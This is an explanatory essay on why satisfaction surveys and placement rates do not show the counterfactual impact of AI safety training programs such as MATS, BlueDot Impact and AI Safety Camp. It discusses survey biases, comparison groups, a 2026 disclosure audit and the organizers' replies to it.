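# Why participant satisfaction surveys do not show the impact of AI safety programs

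## What AI safety programs measure and report

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident or misuse. Several nonprofits run courses, camps and fellowships that prepare people to work on it. They report that participants rate the programs highly and that large shares of alumni go on to jobs in the field. Organizers cite these figures to applicants and donors, but the figures do not necessarily measure what the programs achieve. A program achieves only what would not have happened without it, and people who apply to an AI safety fellowship may well have been heading into the field already. Some kinds of published figures show more about a program's effect than others.

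The programs require very different levels of commitment. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that began in Britain in 2022, runs online introductory courses of 25 to 40 hours, which people take in one intensive week or part-time over several. It reports more than 10,000 alumni. AI Safety Camp is also online and part-time, but participants work on a project instead of following a curriculum. From January to April 2026, they formed teams around projects the organizers had already selected, and each member was expected to work ten hours a week and attend a weekly meeting. MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, is full-time. According to its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, as of September 2026, fellows do research for twelve weeks in Berkeley or London under an established researcher. They get $1,250 a week, housing, meals and a computing budget, and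 can apply for another six to twelve months of funded work. The length varies a little, and MATS says its autumn 2026 fellowship ran for ten weeks. MATS now runs three fellowships a year.

### Four kinds of figure

The simplest figure is the satisfaction rating, a participant's score for how good or useful a program was. Organizers usually collect it as the program ends. When MATS invited applications for summer 2026, it reported that participants had rated its last program 9.4 out of 10 on average, with a median of 10. This very high score is good evidence that fellows thought their time was well spent. It is only evidence about their experience during the program, though, because the careers that the program exists to launch were mostly still ahead of them.

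A placement rate is the share of alumni who later work in AI safety, whether or not the program caused it. In the same call for applications, MATS reported a rate of about 80%. Ryan Kidd, answering for MATS in an appeal to donors, also gave 80%, but only for alumni from before 2025, and listed it with the 9.4 rating under "impact stats". *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, MATS's home page in the summer of 2026, still gave 80% and counted over 527 participants. By September, the count was 631 and the rate was 75%, which is the current figure.

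If those percentages cover everyone counted, about 420 alumni worked in the field at the earlier date and about 470 at the later one, so the number rose even though the share fell. The newest fellows had probably had less time to find work, so the placement rate could drop five points without the fellowship getting any worse.

A program's placement rate also depends on what counts as working in the field. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 78% of the 72 who answered were working on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. That 78% consisted of 49% who had a job or internship in alignment and 29% who were doing research independently. Either 49% or 78% could be a fair placement rate, depending on whether independent research counts. AI Safety Camp gives counts instead of a rate. Its appeal on the crowdfunding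 site Manifund lists 43 jobs in AI safety and 10 new organizations as alumni outcomes. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, a funding proposal from 2026, Ellen also points donors to research, jobs and new organizations. Readers cannot turn such counts into a rate without knowing how many people went through the camp.

As of November 2026, BlueDot Impact states that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course, but it does not say alongside the claim what makes a role impactful or which graduates it followed. If the figure applied to all 10,000 alumni, it would mean 2,500 people, yet BlueDot estimates that only a few thousand people in total are working to make AI go well. The 25% may refer to a smaller group of graduates, or "impactful" may include jobs outside AI safety, such as the biosecurity work for which BlueDot also trains people. It is also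 possible that BlueDot's graduates make up a very large part of the field, which would be remarkable enough to deserve a better-documented figure.

A placement rate is still useful. Unlike a satisfaction rating, it shows where alumni end up. It also puts an upper limit on how many alumni the program could have brought into the field. If only 5 of every 100 alumni went on to AI safety work, that would be enough to conclude that the program was a poor recruiter.

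To turn this upper limit into an estimate of impact, we need to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people, jobs and research without the program. Nobody observes this, so the easiest substitute is a self-reported counterfactual, a participant's own guess at what would have happened. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents (coincidentally the same as the employment figure) told MATS that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. This figure does not separate people who think their paper might well have appeared anyway from people who are nearly sure it would not have. On a separate question about speed, 10% said that MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

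Individual testimonials often take the same form. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as an AI Safety Camp project, guesses in the camp's Manifund appeal that full-time employment in the field would have come at least a year later without the camp. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tells MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the fellowship. Hobbhahn explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that at MATS they could watch one another work before committing to anything. This explanation is more useful than a percentage alone because readers can judge whether it is plausible. Alumni accounts are not always flattering. One respondent to the 2024 survey thought a move into technical research would have been unlikely without MATS, and put the chance that this was a change for the better at under 70%.

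Alumni cannot observe how their careers would have gone without the program. MATS acknowledges this in its analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, where it advises treating alumni's attributions as a subjective view, "not a controlled estimate". In that survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé and 24 with professional connections. Such answers are fairly good evidence of how alumni think the program helped, but poor evidence of how much it helped.

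An effect measured against a comparison group uses other people's careers, instead of a guess, to estimate what would have happened without the program. An evaluator finds people who resemble the participants but did not attend, follows both groups for the same length of time, applies one definition of working in the field to everybody, and calculates the difference in outcomes. This difference estimates what the program changed if the groups were alike at the start. Otherwise, some of it is a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who got in and not from what the program did. The estimate can therefore be wrong, but it is the only one of the four kinds of figure that directly addresses how many more people entered the field, or how much sooner. An audit of 17 AI safety talent programs found none that had published such an estimate.

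### An invented example

Suppose that 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 of them then go to work in AI safety. Suppose also that 70 of them would have done so without the fellowship, though no real evaluator could know this.

Suppose 80 of a program's 100 participants enter AI safety, a placement rate of 80%, and 70 of them would have entered anyway. Conversion, which means bringing in people who would not otherwise have entered the field, is then 80 − 70 = 10 people. The program may also have accelerated the other 70, which means helping them enter sooner or better prepared. If each of them starts a year early and doesn't also leave a year early, acceleration adds 70 person-years of work, not counting any gain from better preparation.

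Now suppose all 80 were already on their way into the field and entered it at the same time as they would have without the fellowship.

| Invented cohort of 100 alumni | Program with an effect | Program with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Enter AI safety | 80 | 80 |
| Would have entered anyway | 70 | 80 |
| Conversion | 10 people | 0 |
| Acceleration | 70 person-years | 0 |
| Placement rate | 80% | 80% |
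| Average satisfaction rating | 9 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |

The two figures that organizers can collect most easily are the same in both columns. A 9 in the right-hand column is plausible. In the 2024 survey, an alumnus told MATS how amazing it was to spend two months on research without having to think about food or logistics. People can be grateful for an experience like that and rate it highly even if it doesn't change their career.

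Kidd puts the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800. At that price, the invented cohort costs $4.08 million, or $51,000 for each alumnus in the field and $408,000 for each person converted. A donor who mistakes the first number for the second underestimates the cost of converting someone by a factor of eight. In the no-effect case, the program converts no one, however much donors spend.

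The $408,000 figure is unfair to the program because it gives no credit for acceleration, which is hard to compare with conversion because the two come in different units. Ten converts who each stay for seven years supply 70 person-years, as many as the other 70 people supply by arriving early. If the converts stay for twenty years, conversion is worth nearly three times as much as acceleration. If only the next three years matter, the converts supply 30 person-years in that time, and acceleration is worth more than twice as much. So even if a funder knows every number, which kind of program looks best depends on how soon they think the work is needed. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* tries to make this distinction for real alumni, separating 20 people who BlueDot believes would mostly not be in the field otherwise from 85 whom it says it accelerated.

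The ten converts are a net figure. A program that brought in 12 people and put off 2 who would otherwise have entered the field would have the same net figure. Such losses are plausible, since one respondent to the 2024 MATS survey called the experience slightly negative overall and said that it had slowed their involvement in AI safety, though not only through the program's fault.

### What ratings are good for

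Ratings still work well when participants compare things they have experienced, such as one session with another. Participants can report that the fifth week felt slow without having to imagine a different career.

Organizers who have both attendance data and participant feedback can see when attendance is falling and get some idea why. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) looked at BlueDot's attendance together with what participants said they valued. Attendance at session 8 was 67%, down from 71% in the previous run, and Jones suspected that the cause was a new session that had made the course a week longer. Over the same period, the share of participants who completed a project rose from 36% to 50%. BlueDot Impact recalls that at the start of 2023 it had no idea whether students were completing the readings, and its attendance records were patchy.

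Ratings also help organizers compare mentors. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship either the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. MATS found that the mentors who added less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. A program can use this finding to choose mentors for the next round without having to judge what the fellows would otherwise have done with their year.

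Satisfaction also matters because unhappy participants may leave. BlueDot made its early courses part-time because it expected the most capable participants to already have demanding jobs, and people with demanding jobs will drop a course that wastes their evenings. AI Safety Camp needs its teams to keep participating for three months. If satisfaction falls in the second week, organizers can still respond, but they won't learn how participants' careers developed until long after the program ends.

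The overall score is the least useful one to collect for all these purposes. The median MATS rating was 10 out of 10, so at least half of the participants who answered gave the highest mark. An average of 9.4 has little room to rise, so an excellent cohort would score about the same as a good one. Questions about a single session or a named mentor are more likely to reveal something to fix.

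## The case against inferring impact from participant surveys

Critics of the programs suspect that a real fellowship could be much closer to the invented program with no effect than readers would conclude from its figures. Some alumni never answer the survey. Those who do were promising to begin with, because they got through a demanding admissions process. They can only guess what they would have done without the program, and they have reasons to guess in its favor. MATS's 2024 survey is the best place to look for these errors, because MATS published enough detail for outsiders to find them. Programs that publish less probably make the same errors.

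### Alumni who did not answer

Of the roughly 157 alumni of MATS's first four programs, 72 (46%) answered its survey and about 85 did not. The published placement rate of 78% (56 of 72) holds for alumni in general only if those who did not respond resembled those who did. If the two groups differed, the rate has nonresponse bias.

The error could be large. If none of the 85 missing alumni worked in alignment, the true share was 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all of them did, it was 141 out of 157, or 90%. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the survey alone is not enough to narrow the range. If the missing alumni worked in alignment half as often as the respondents, the true share was about 57%, which would still be respectable but less impressive than the share among respondents.

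Critics expect nonresponse bias to make the program look more successful than it is. Someone who has gone back to an ordinary software job has little reason to fill in a career survey about AI safety, and may find it embarrassing. This seems right on balance, although people with all-consuming jobs at AI companies ignore surveys too.

A correction that MATS made to its report suggests how much a few responses can change the smaller percentages. One of the 72 respondents (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Two more alumni in capabilities work answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Adding only these two would be misleading, as MATS pointed out, because several other alumni also answered late, but it would roughly triple the figure, to 3 out of 74 (4.1%).

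Nonresponse is the easiest of the four errors to correct, at least for placement rates, because most people's employers are public knowledge. MATS said at the time that it was separately looking up where each alumnus had ended up. But public records don't show what the 85 people who didn't respond think the fellowship did for them.

### People who were already on their way

Even if all 157 had answered, the placement rate would still include a selection effect. Selective programs look for able people who know the research and want a career in it, and these people are the most likely to enter the field on their own.

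Applicants also select themselves, even for courses that turn few people away. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that people take such a course because they are already interested in the topic, so organizers will never know which of the participants' later steps the course caused.

Critics see a hint of this selection effect in MATS's own survey. The stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month, and 30% of respondents, or about 22 people, said they would have attended without one. Anyone willing to work unpaid for two months is strongly committed, and such people tend to enter the field anyway. On this reading, MATS may be presenting its skill at choosing people as evidence of how much it helps them.

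The 30% is suggestive but falls well short of proof. The question was about money, and a person may be willing to go without pay because they badly need what the fellowship offers. A graduate who knows nobody in the field, for example, might gladly pay to attend and might also be the person whose career it changes most. Answers also depend on savings, since some equally committed people cannot afford two months without income. And respondents were answering a hypothetical question after they had already enjoyed the fellowship. At most, the result shows that money was not what drew these 22 people in.

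### What alumni can know about the alternative

One way to try to avoid the selection problem is to ask alumni what would have happened without the program. MATS asked this about publications, and 78% said theirs "possibly" or "probably" depended on the fellowship. Only 68% of respondents, about 49 people, had published any alignment research, so the 78% is presumably a share of those 49, or about 38 people. The bar for a publication was also fairly low, since the most common kind was a post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with alignment researchers.

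How much MATS contributed depends heavily on how those 38 people split between the two answers. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance that the publication would not have appeared, and "probably" means an 80% chance. If all 38 people chose "possibly", MATS was responsible for about 8 publications. If they all chose "probably", it was responsible for about 30. The published figure would be 78% in both cases. An honest person can also almost always answer "possibly", since hardly anyone can rule out that a paper depended on where they spent the summer. MATS presumably has the separate counts and could publish them with little effort.

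Separate counts would still be counts of respondents' guesses about what would have happened without MATS. One respondent, who had organized two conferences, ticked three boxes to describe MATS's influence: probably no version would have happened otherwise, MATS had sped things up by less than six months, and MATS had sped things up by more than six months. These answers cannot all be true of one conference, and they are hard to reconcile even across two. Another respondent, who reasoned more carefully, thought that without MATS they would probably have spent more time learning to code at first but then some of their later time on theory, so their total time programming would have been about the same.

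Alumni can give a sensible answer about their own plans, but their careers also depend on other people's decisions, most of which they never see. They don't know which other fellowship would have taken them, or which researcher would have answered an unsolicited email. They also usually don't know whether someone equally good would have filled the job they now hold.

People can be wrong about whether a program helped them. The best-known example is the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, an attempt to prevent delinquency among boys in two Massachusetts cities. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how psychologists sorted boys aged 5 to 13 into closely matched pairs, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counselor. The counselors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They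 tutored the boys, took them on trips and advised their families. The other boys got no special services. Wartime shortages reduced the study to 253 pairs and ended the program in 1945.

Thirty years later, the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men and asked whether the program had helped them. Two-thirds of those who responded thought it had (McCord 1990, in *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts*). Yet the men who had counselors as boys had fared no better than the others on any outcome, and worse on several. They were more likely to have symptoms of alcoholism or mental illness, to have died before 35 and, if they had committed one crime, to have committed another (Northeastern University, *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*). McCord concluded that neither the program's counselors nor the boys were "good judges of its effects".

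Some of the apparent harm may have been temporary or due to chance. When Welsh and colleagues followed up 72 years after the program ended, 88% of the men had died, and the two groups' death rates did not differ significantly. But even if the program did no harm, the men's opinions of it did not match the measured results. Most of those who answered felt that the program had helped them, although three follow-ups had found no benefit.

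The comparison with AI safety fellowships is loose because the boys did not volunteer, McCord was asking middle-aged men about their childhoods, and the outcomes were crime and health. A researcher who got a job last year through a mentor's introduction knows much more about how that happened than these men knew about the program's effect on their lives. So the study is no reason to suspect that fellowships do harm, and we can't use it to estimate how often adults misjudge a recent program. But it does show that a large majority of participants can be wrong about whether a program helped them. Without the coin toss, the study's main result would have been that two-thirds of the men said the program had helped, which is much like the figures that AI safety programs publish today.

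### Gratitude, and the feeling of having learned

Gratitude can raise alumni's estimates of a program's influence as well as their ratings, and someone who interrupted a PhD to attend also has a motive to believe that the interruption was worthwhile. One alumnus called MATS the most significant event of their life apart from reading a well-known series of online essays on rationality, but added that this view might change after enough years. When alumni were asked how MATS had affected their progress through job interviews, only 8% said that it had not contributed. It may have helped the other 92%, but people readily share credit with an organization that has fed and housed them, and may feel ungrateful if they refuse.

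This is the most speculative of the critics' points, because they have not measured how much gratitude inflates the answers. There is also some evidence against it. When MATS asked alumni whether the program had made any outcome worse, several answered frankly. One said that leaving for unrelated work had slightly strained relations with their PhD supervisor, and another said that preparing a proposal and a five-minute talk had taken a lot of time away from research.

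Researchers have much better evidence that people can misjudge how much they have learned. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 149 introductory physics students at Harvard between two rooms for two class meetings. In each meeting, one room listened to a polished lecture while the other worked on the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The rooms swapped methods for the second meeting, and both methods used the same slides and handouts.

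Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test after the active class, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and half of one is a substantial difference in education.) Deslauriers and colleagues think the students mistook the extra effort for a sign that they were learning badly. An organizer who chose between the two methods by satisfaction rating would have picked the one that produced lower test scores.

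The error is not always in that direction. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with 146 second-year medical students. Active sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and the feeling of learning by 0.56. The students had already worked in teams during their first year, so the effort may not have put them off.

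The agreement between feeling of learning and test scores did not hold for the medical students who had done best in their first year, who are the closest match to people who get into a selective fellowship. Their feeling of learning rose by 0.48 standard deviations, while their test scores rose by only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from no gain. The broader agreement is therefore less reassuring for a fellowship than it looks, even though fellowship participants are also past the introductory stage.

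Both experiments used sessions of 90 minutes or less and asked participants for their judgment immediately afterwards. Fellows have months to find out whether their own experiments work, and mentors who tell them when they don't, so their sense of what they have learned should be more accurate than a student's after one class. The Harvard result may even mean that satisfaction ratings understate the value of a demanding fellowship. It also means that a program could raise its ratings by making the work easier.

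### Ratings across many courses

Evidence about longer courses comes from workplace training. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria*, Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues (1998) pooled 34 studies to see whether trainees who gave higher ratings also did better. They analyzed ratings of how enjoyable a course was separately from ratings of how useful it was. They reported each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

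| Trainees' rating | Correlation with learning at the end of training | Correlation with later job performance |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Usefulness | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| The two combined | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Enjoyment barely predicted either outcome. Usefulness ratings did better, and they predicted job performance slightly better than tests of what trainees had learned, whose correlation with performance was only 0.11. This supports asking participants. Still, a correlation of 0.21 means that ratings account for only about 4% of the variation in performance, and the 0.18 figure is based on only three correlations.

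Alliger and colleagues suggest that usefulness ratings do relatively well because trainees know the workplace they are returning to and can tell whether it will let them apply what they learned. Most fellows have no such job to return to, so they are less able to judge. Sitzmann's later review, *A review and meta-analysis of the nomological network of trainee reactions*, also casts doubt on the advantage of asking about usefulness, because it found that the two kinds of rating did not differ in how they related to learning. However, ratings did predict gains in motivation, which matter if a program wants its alumni to persist in a difficult field.

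Donors comparing several programs may want to rank them by participant ratings. Universities have compared teachers by student ratings for decades, and researchers have tested this method in courses with many sections, where different instructors teach the same material and all students take the same exam. If ratings reflect good teaching, the sections with the best-rated instructors should score highest. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, collected 97 such studies and found an average correlation of 0.23 between instructors' ratings and exam results.

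The correlation was lower still, at 0.16, in the 34 studies that allowed for students' earlier knowledge or ability, and the data were compatible with zero. Many of the studies were also very small, with ten or fewer course sections. A study that small reaches statistical significance only if its correlation is very large, and journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the published studies exaggerate the link. When Uttl and colleagues corrected for this as well, the correlation was −0.06, effectively zero.

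This applies quite well to ranking fellowships by satisfaction, and fellowships may be harder to rank than university instructors. They have no common exam, they admit different kinds of people, and if their average ratings are all close to MATS's 9.4 out of 10, the ratings barely distinguish them. However, the research on training and teaching tests only whether higher ratings go with better results, not whether a course works. If a course helped everyone equally, ratings and results would be uncorrelated however much it helped. A weak correlation is therefore a good reason to ignore a high rating, but it isn't evidence that the program failed.

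### How much the programs disclose

A 2026 audit of 17 AI safety programs, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp, found no published comparison groups. An evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs carried it out. The auditor used AI to search for what each program had published about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

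| What the program publishes | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures that it chose before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats about method next to its headline figure | 2 |

The lack of a comparison group (first row) matters most to the dispute about impact, but the missing response rate (second row) is harder to excuse, because reporting one takes a single sentence while setting up a comparison group takes work. Without a response rate, readers cannot calculate even a simple range like the 36% to 90% given for MATS's placement rate. Unfortunately, MATS has received more criticism here than programs that disclosed less, because it was more open.

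The auditor also found some of the most impressive numbers in the sources that gave the least information. LASR Labs, which runs a research program in London, states only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for careers in AI policy, gives a figure of 70% in an appeal for donations. Only Talos gives the counts, 58 of 83 alumni. Neither organization had published a report explaining how it arrived at its figure.

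The audit covered only public documents, so a program that had followed up its rejected applicants and shown the results only to a funder would still get a zero in the first row. Unpublished evaluations do exist. After the audit appeared, ML4Good, a training program that was not among the 17, released an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome, but no comparison group.

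## How programs and funders defend their approach

Laura Thomas-Walters published her audit as *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), and people who run and fund such programs argued about it in the comments. Hardly anyone defended satisfaction ratings or placement rates as measures of impact. Most defenders of the programs replied either that the critics were looking for the wrong kind of impact, or that the studies the critics wanted would cost more than they were worth.

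### Getting people there sooner

Ryan Kidd mainly replied that MATS exists to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. Kidd said that some alumni would not have been hired without the program, but that producing such hires was not its main goal. MATS therefore picks the strongest applicants it can find and gives them mentors, colleagues and computing power. On this view, it doesn't matter much that 70 of the 80 successful alumni in the invented cohort would have entered the field anyway, as long as the program helped them enter it sooner.

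Kidd was already making this defense in 2024, before the audit, arguing that researchers take a long time to train and often need something like an apprenticeship, which few people can offer. Without MATS, Kidd said, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with a lot of AI safety research and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Kidd added that many fellows had held or could have had well-paid jobs in industry, and had accepted stipends of $30 to $50 an hour instead. Accepting lower pay is better evidence than a survey answer because it cost the fellows money, so they must have expected the fellowship to be worthwhile. But like a willingness to attend unpaid, it may only show how committed they were, and it doesn't show how much time they saved.

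Thomas-Walters replied that a focus on acceleration might make the program easier to evaluate. An evaluator could compare fellows with near-miss applicants, who scored just below the admission cutoff, by counting the months from the admission decision to each person's first job in AI safety. If fellows typically took 8 months and near-miss applicants took 14, the fellowship probably saved fellows about 6 months. At present, the best available figures are alumni's guesses about how much sooner they published.

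The count would need some care. Fellows can spend up to a year in funded research after the main program, so they could look fast or slow to find a job depending on whether that research counts as one. Some unsuccessful applicants also try again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 (26%) had applied before. If an applicant is rejected in one round and accepted in the next, the rejection only delays their start at MATS by a few months.

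The two groups must also have applied at about the same time. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs research training and supports university groups, estimates that its most promising participants now start to have an impact within 5 to 9 months, down from 1 to 3 years when it began in 2024. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led people to drop out of university or leave good jobs to work on AI safety. Rejected applicants have presumably felt the same urgency. A program that compared its 2026 alumni with its 2024 alumni would therefore seem to have become much better at accelerating careers, even if it had not changed.

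### A few exceptional alumni

Another defense is that most of a program's value comes from very few people. A commenter who has worked with ML4Good roughly estimated that the best three participants in a cohort of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A study of applicants near the cutoff might miss most of the program's effect, because it would compare the fifteenth-best applicant with the sixteenth.

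Thomas-Walters thought this argument worked against the programs. The most impressive applicants achieve the most, but they are also the most likely to enter the field without the program. The program may make the biggest difference to people near the cutoff, even though each of them achieves less.

Both arguments assume that organizers can tell at admission who will be exceptional, and there is some reason to doubt it. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who eventually did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". MATS (2026) analyzed its own admissions and found that information from applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three successive cohorts. A coding test predicted who got in, but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards. These figures cover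 only people who were admitted, so applications are probably better at separating strong candidates from weak ones in the whole pool.

The ML4Good commenter, by contrast, could not recall anyone from the bottom 10% of an admitted group who later performed in the top 10%. But the bottom 10% of a group of 15 is one or two people, so it would take many cohorts to notice an exception. If future top performers are hard to spot, some of them will be near the cutoff, and a comparison there would miss less than the defenders fear. It would also be less safe to assume that they would have succeeded anyway, since nobody else would have spotted them either.

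New organizations support the defenders' case better than exceptional individuals do. A talented researcher can often find another job, but a founder also needs a cofounder, and Marius Hobbhahn has explained how MATS helped with this at Apollo Research. Kidd also cites Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research organization started by MATS alumni. Hoogland thought that Timaeus's research agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later.

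A comparison group would help little here. If two of 120 fellows founded organizations and one of 120 rejected applicants did, the difference could easily be due to chance. Detailed histories of how each organization began would be more informative, particularly if they included interviews with cofounders and early funders.

### Saving employers the search

Some commenters argued that fellowships help employers even when they don't change who enters the field. An organization with hundreds of applications can learn something from a candidate's acceptance into a competitive program, and much more from a mentor who has watched that candidate work for three months. This partly answers the critics' complaint about selection, because employers would benefit from MATS's choices even if choosing people were most of what it does well.

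In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what the field needed, and their answers support this argument. Organizations care most about whether they or someone they trust has worked with a candidate. They have so few senior people to supervise new staff that they can tolerate few hiring mistakes.

Thomas-Walters accepted that screening was a real service, and suggested measuring its value by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. The hypothetical cohort cost $51,000 for each alumnus in the field, so screening alone would justify the fellowship only if it saved employers about that much per hire. Advertising and interviews are unlikely to cost that much, but a bad hire might if a senior researcher spends months trying to make it work.

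If screening were the main benefit, though, the fellowship could be much shorter. Some of the organizations that MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many candidates but would leave less time for research. However, MATS also heard that three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. So the present length may be longer than a basic check requires but still too short to assess independence, which employers find hardest to judge.

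### Would someone else have filled the job?

Even if a study showed that a fellow would never have entered AI safety without the program, the field might not have gained anyone, because the employer might otherwise have hired somebody just as good. Neither alumni nor rejected applicants can establish whether that would have happened, and Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs had published anything about it.

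Accounting for displaced candidates could change the results a great deal. Suppose six of the ten converts in the invented cohort took jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled, and those people left the field. The fellowship then added only four people, at $1.02 million each. The benefit of starting careers earlier shrinks too, since someone who starts a job a year early may be taking it from another candidate. The loss is smaller if that candidate finds other work in AI safety.

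Replacement is most likely where good candidates outnumber jobs, which seems to be the case for junior researchers. MATS's interviewees described many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Weronika Żurek's review of talent constraints, which Thomas-Walters cites, likewise suggests that AI safety is short of senior mentors, experienced operators, grantmakers and people who can build up the field. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programs in 2026. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the biggest shortage was now of generalists, who run projects and organizations, rather than researchers. None of these sources measured how often employers had an equally good second choice, and MATS and Kairos both have programs to promote. But MATS, which mainly trains junior researchers, had little to gain from reporting that they were not the scarcest people in the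 field.

The best argument for the programs comes from the same interviews. Many organizations hire only people who can work with minimal supervision. If a fellowship teaches someone to work that way, an employer may get a researcher it could not otherwise have hired. It is unclear how often three months is long enough to do that.

The replacement problem also applies less to alumni who start organizations, because they create jobs instead of taking them. Kidd argued in 2024 that fellowships train mentors too, which is especially relevant to the shortage of senior people. Several MATS mentors, including the researcher Neel Nanda, credit the program with helping them learn to lead research, a benefit that placement rates don't measure.

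MATS pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 volunteer mentors in each round, and Kidd's figure of $40,800 per additional fellow presumably leaves out the mentors' time. If experienced researchers are what the field lacks most, that time could be one of the most valuable resources the program uses. One commenter on the audit argued that programs should stop worrying about whether they work, since they "certainly aren't hurting anyone". But a program that had no effect on its fellows would still use a lot of time that senior researchers could have spent on their own work.

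Employers could answer the replacement question with fairly little effort. Thomas-Walters suggests asking them, whenever they fill a job, who the other finalists were and what they would have done without the person they chose. The closest example Thomas-Walters found was a report by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours on its headhunting. In 15 cases, an organization had hired someone it was not otherwise considering, though it may still have had an equally good alternative.

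### Objections to a lottery

The most reliable way to measure a fellowship's effect would be to select at random from qualified applicants and follow both those accepted and those rejected. When a commenter suggested that MATS try this for one round, Kidd objected for several reasons.

Kidd expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, within a few years. In that case every cohort matters, and even slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. The mentors also choose the fellows. They are unpaid and want to work only with the best people, and MATS cannot make them accept anyone else. Finally, the results that matter most, such as new organizations and leading roles, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear.

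The objection about mentors is the most serious, because a program that lost its best mentors would no longer be the program under study. It rules out a lottery among all applicants, but perhaps not a more limited one. Another commenter suggested holding the lottery only among the best applicants, with twice as many people in the pool as there are places. Mentors already rank more people than MATS can admit. In summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. It could fill the last few places by lottery from among applicants whom mentors had already ranked.

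Such a lottery probably wouldn't lower the quality of the cohort much, because applications only weakly predict mentors' later ratings. One commenter pointed out that it would still feel unfair to a strong applicant who lost. Another thought it could be fair if everyone knew the rules in advance, and proposed giving the losers a certificate showing they had qualified.

MATS could still use results that took 18 months to arrive. It runs three fellowships a year, so it would have them in time for the fifth round after the experiment. If Kidd is right that only a few years remain, that would leave some rounds to improve, though not many. Kidd asked what MATS would do differently with the results. The commenter who had proposed the trial replied that it might show, for example, that the fellowship gets people more jobs but not better ones, and the organizers could then change the program.

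Kidd's objections do not rule out a study of past applicants. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, such a study would not force mentors to take fellows they don't want or make any cohort worse. People who applied in 2024 have already had the 6 to 18 months that Kidd says are necessary. The study would be less reliable than a lottery because the applicants who got in may have been better to begin with, but short timelines are a reason to prefer it, since an evaluator could start immediately.

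### What funders may know

Thomas-Walters estimates that AI safety talent programs have received at least $70 million. Funders may have better evidence of these programs' impact than the public does. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, has done several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact but has never published them. He expects that it did the same for its other large grantees.

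A reasonable explanation for why well-funded programs publish so little is that they have already satisfied their funders. Kidd suggested that AI Safety Camp, by contrast, commissioned an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise funds. But outsiders can't tell whether Coefficient Giving compared MATS fellows with people outside the program or only studied the same alumni more carefully. Its continued support is some evidence that well-informed people think MATS works, and much weaker evidence that they have measured its effect.

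Kidd also doubted that outside evaluators would do better. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable, but said it would need people who understand AI safety strategy, and that such people are hard to hire. Researchers still disagree, for instance, about whether training AI models on human feedback has been good or bad for safety, so an evaluator who merely counts papers on the subject won't know whether to count them for or against a program.

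This is a good argument about the value of alumni's work, but it is much weaker on whether they would have done the work anyway. An evaluator can find out how many rejected applicants now work in AI safety without having an opinion about human feedback. Coefficient Giving could therefore have its own experts judge the value of the work and ask an outsider to assess whether alumni would have done it anyway.

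A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, has made the general case for funding these programs. AI safety organizations compete for a small number of people who can contribute immediately, while many able people lack the training and connections to get in. A few months' stipend is a cheap way to help them, and some will go on to train others. People will also remain useful if priorities change, which matters in a field so unsure of what it should do.

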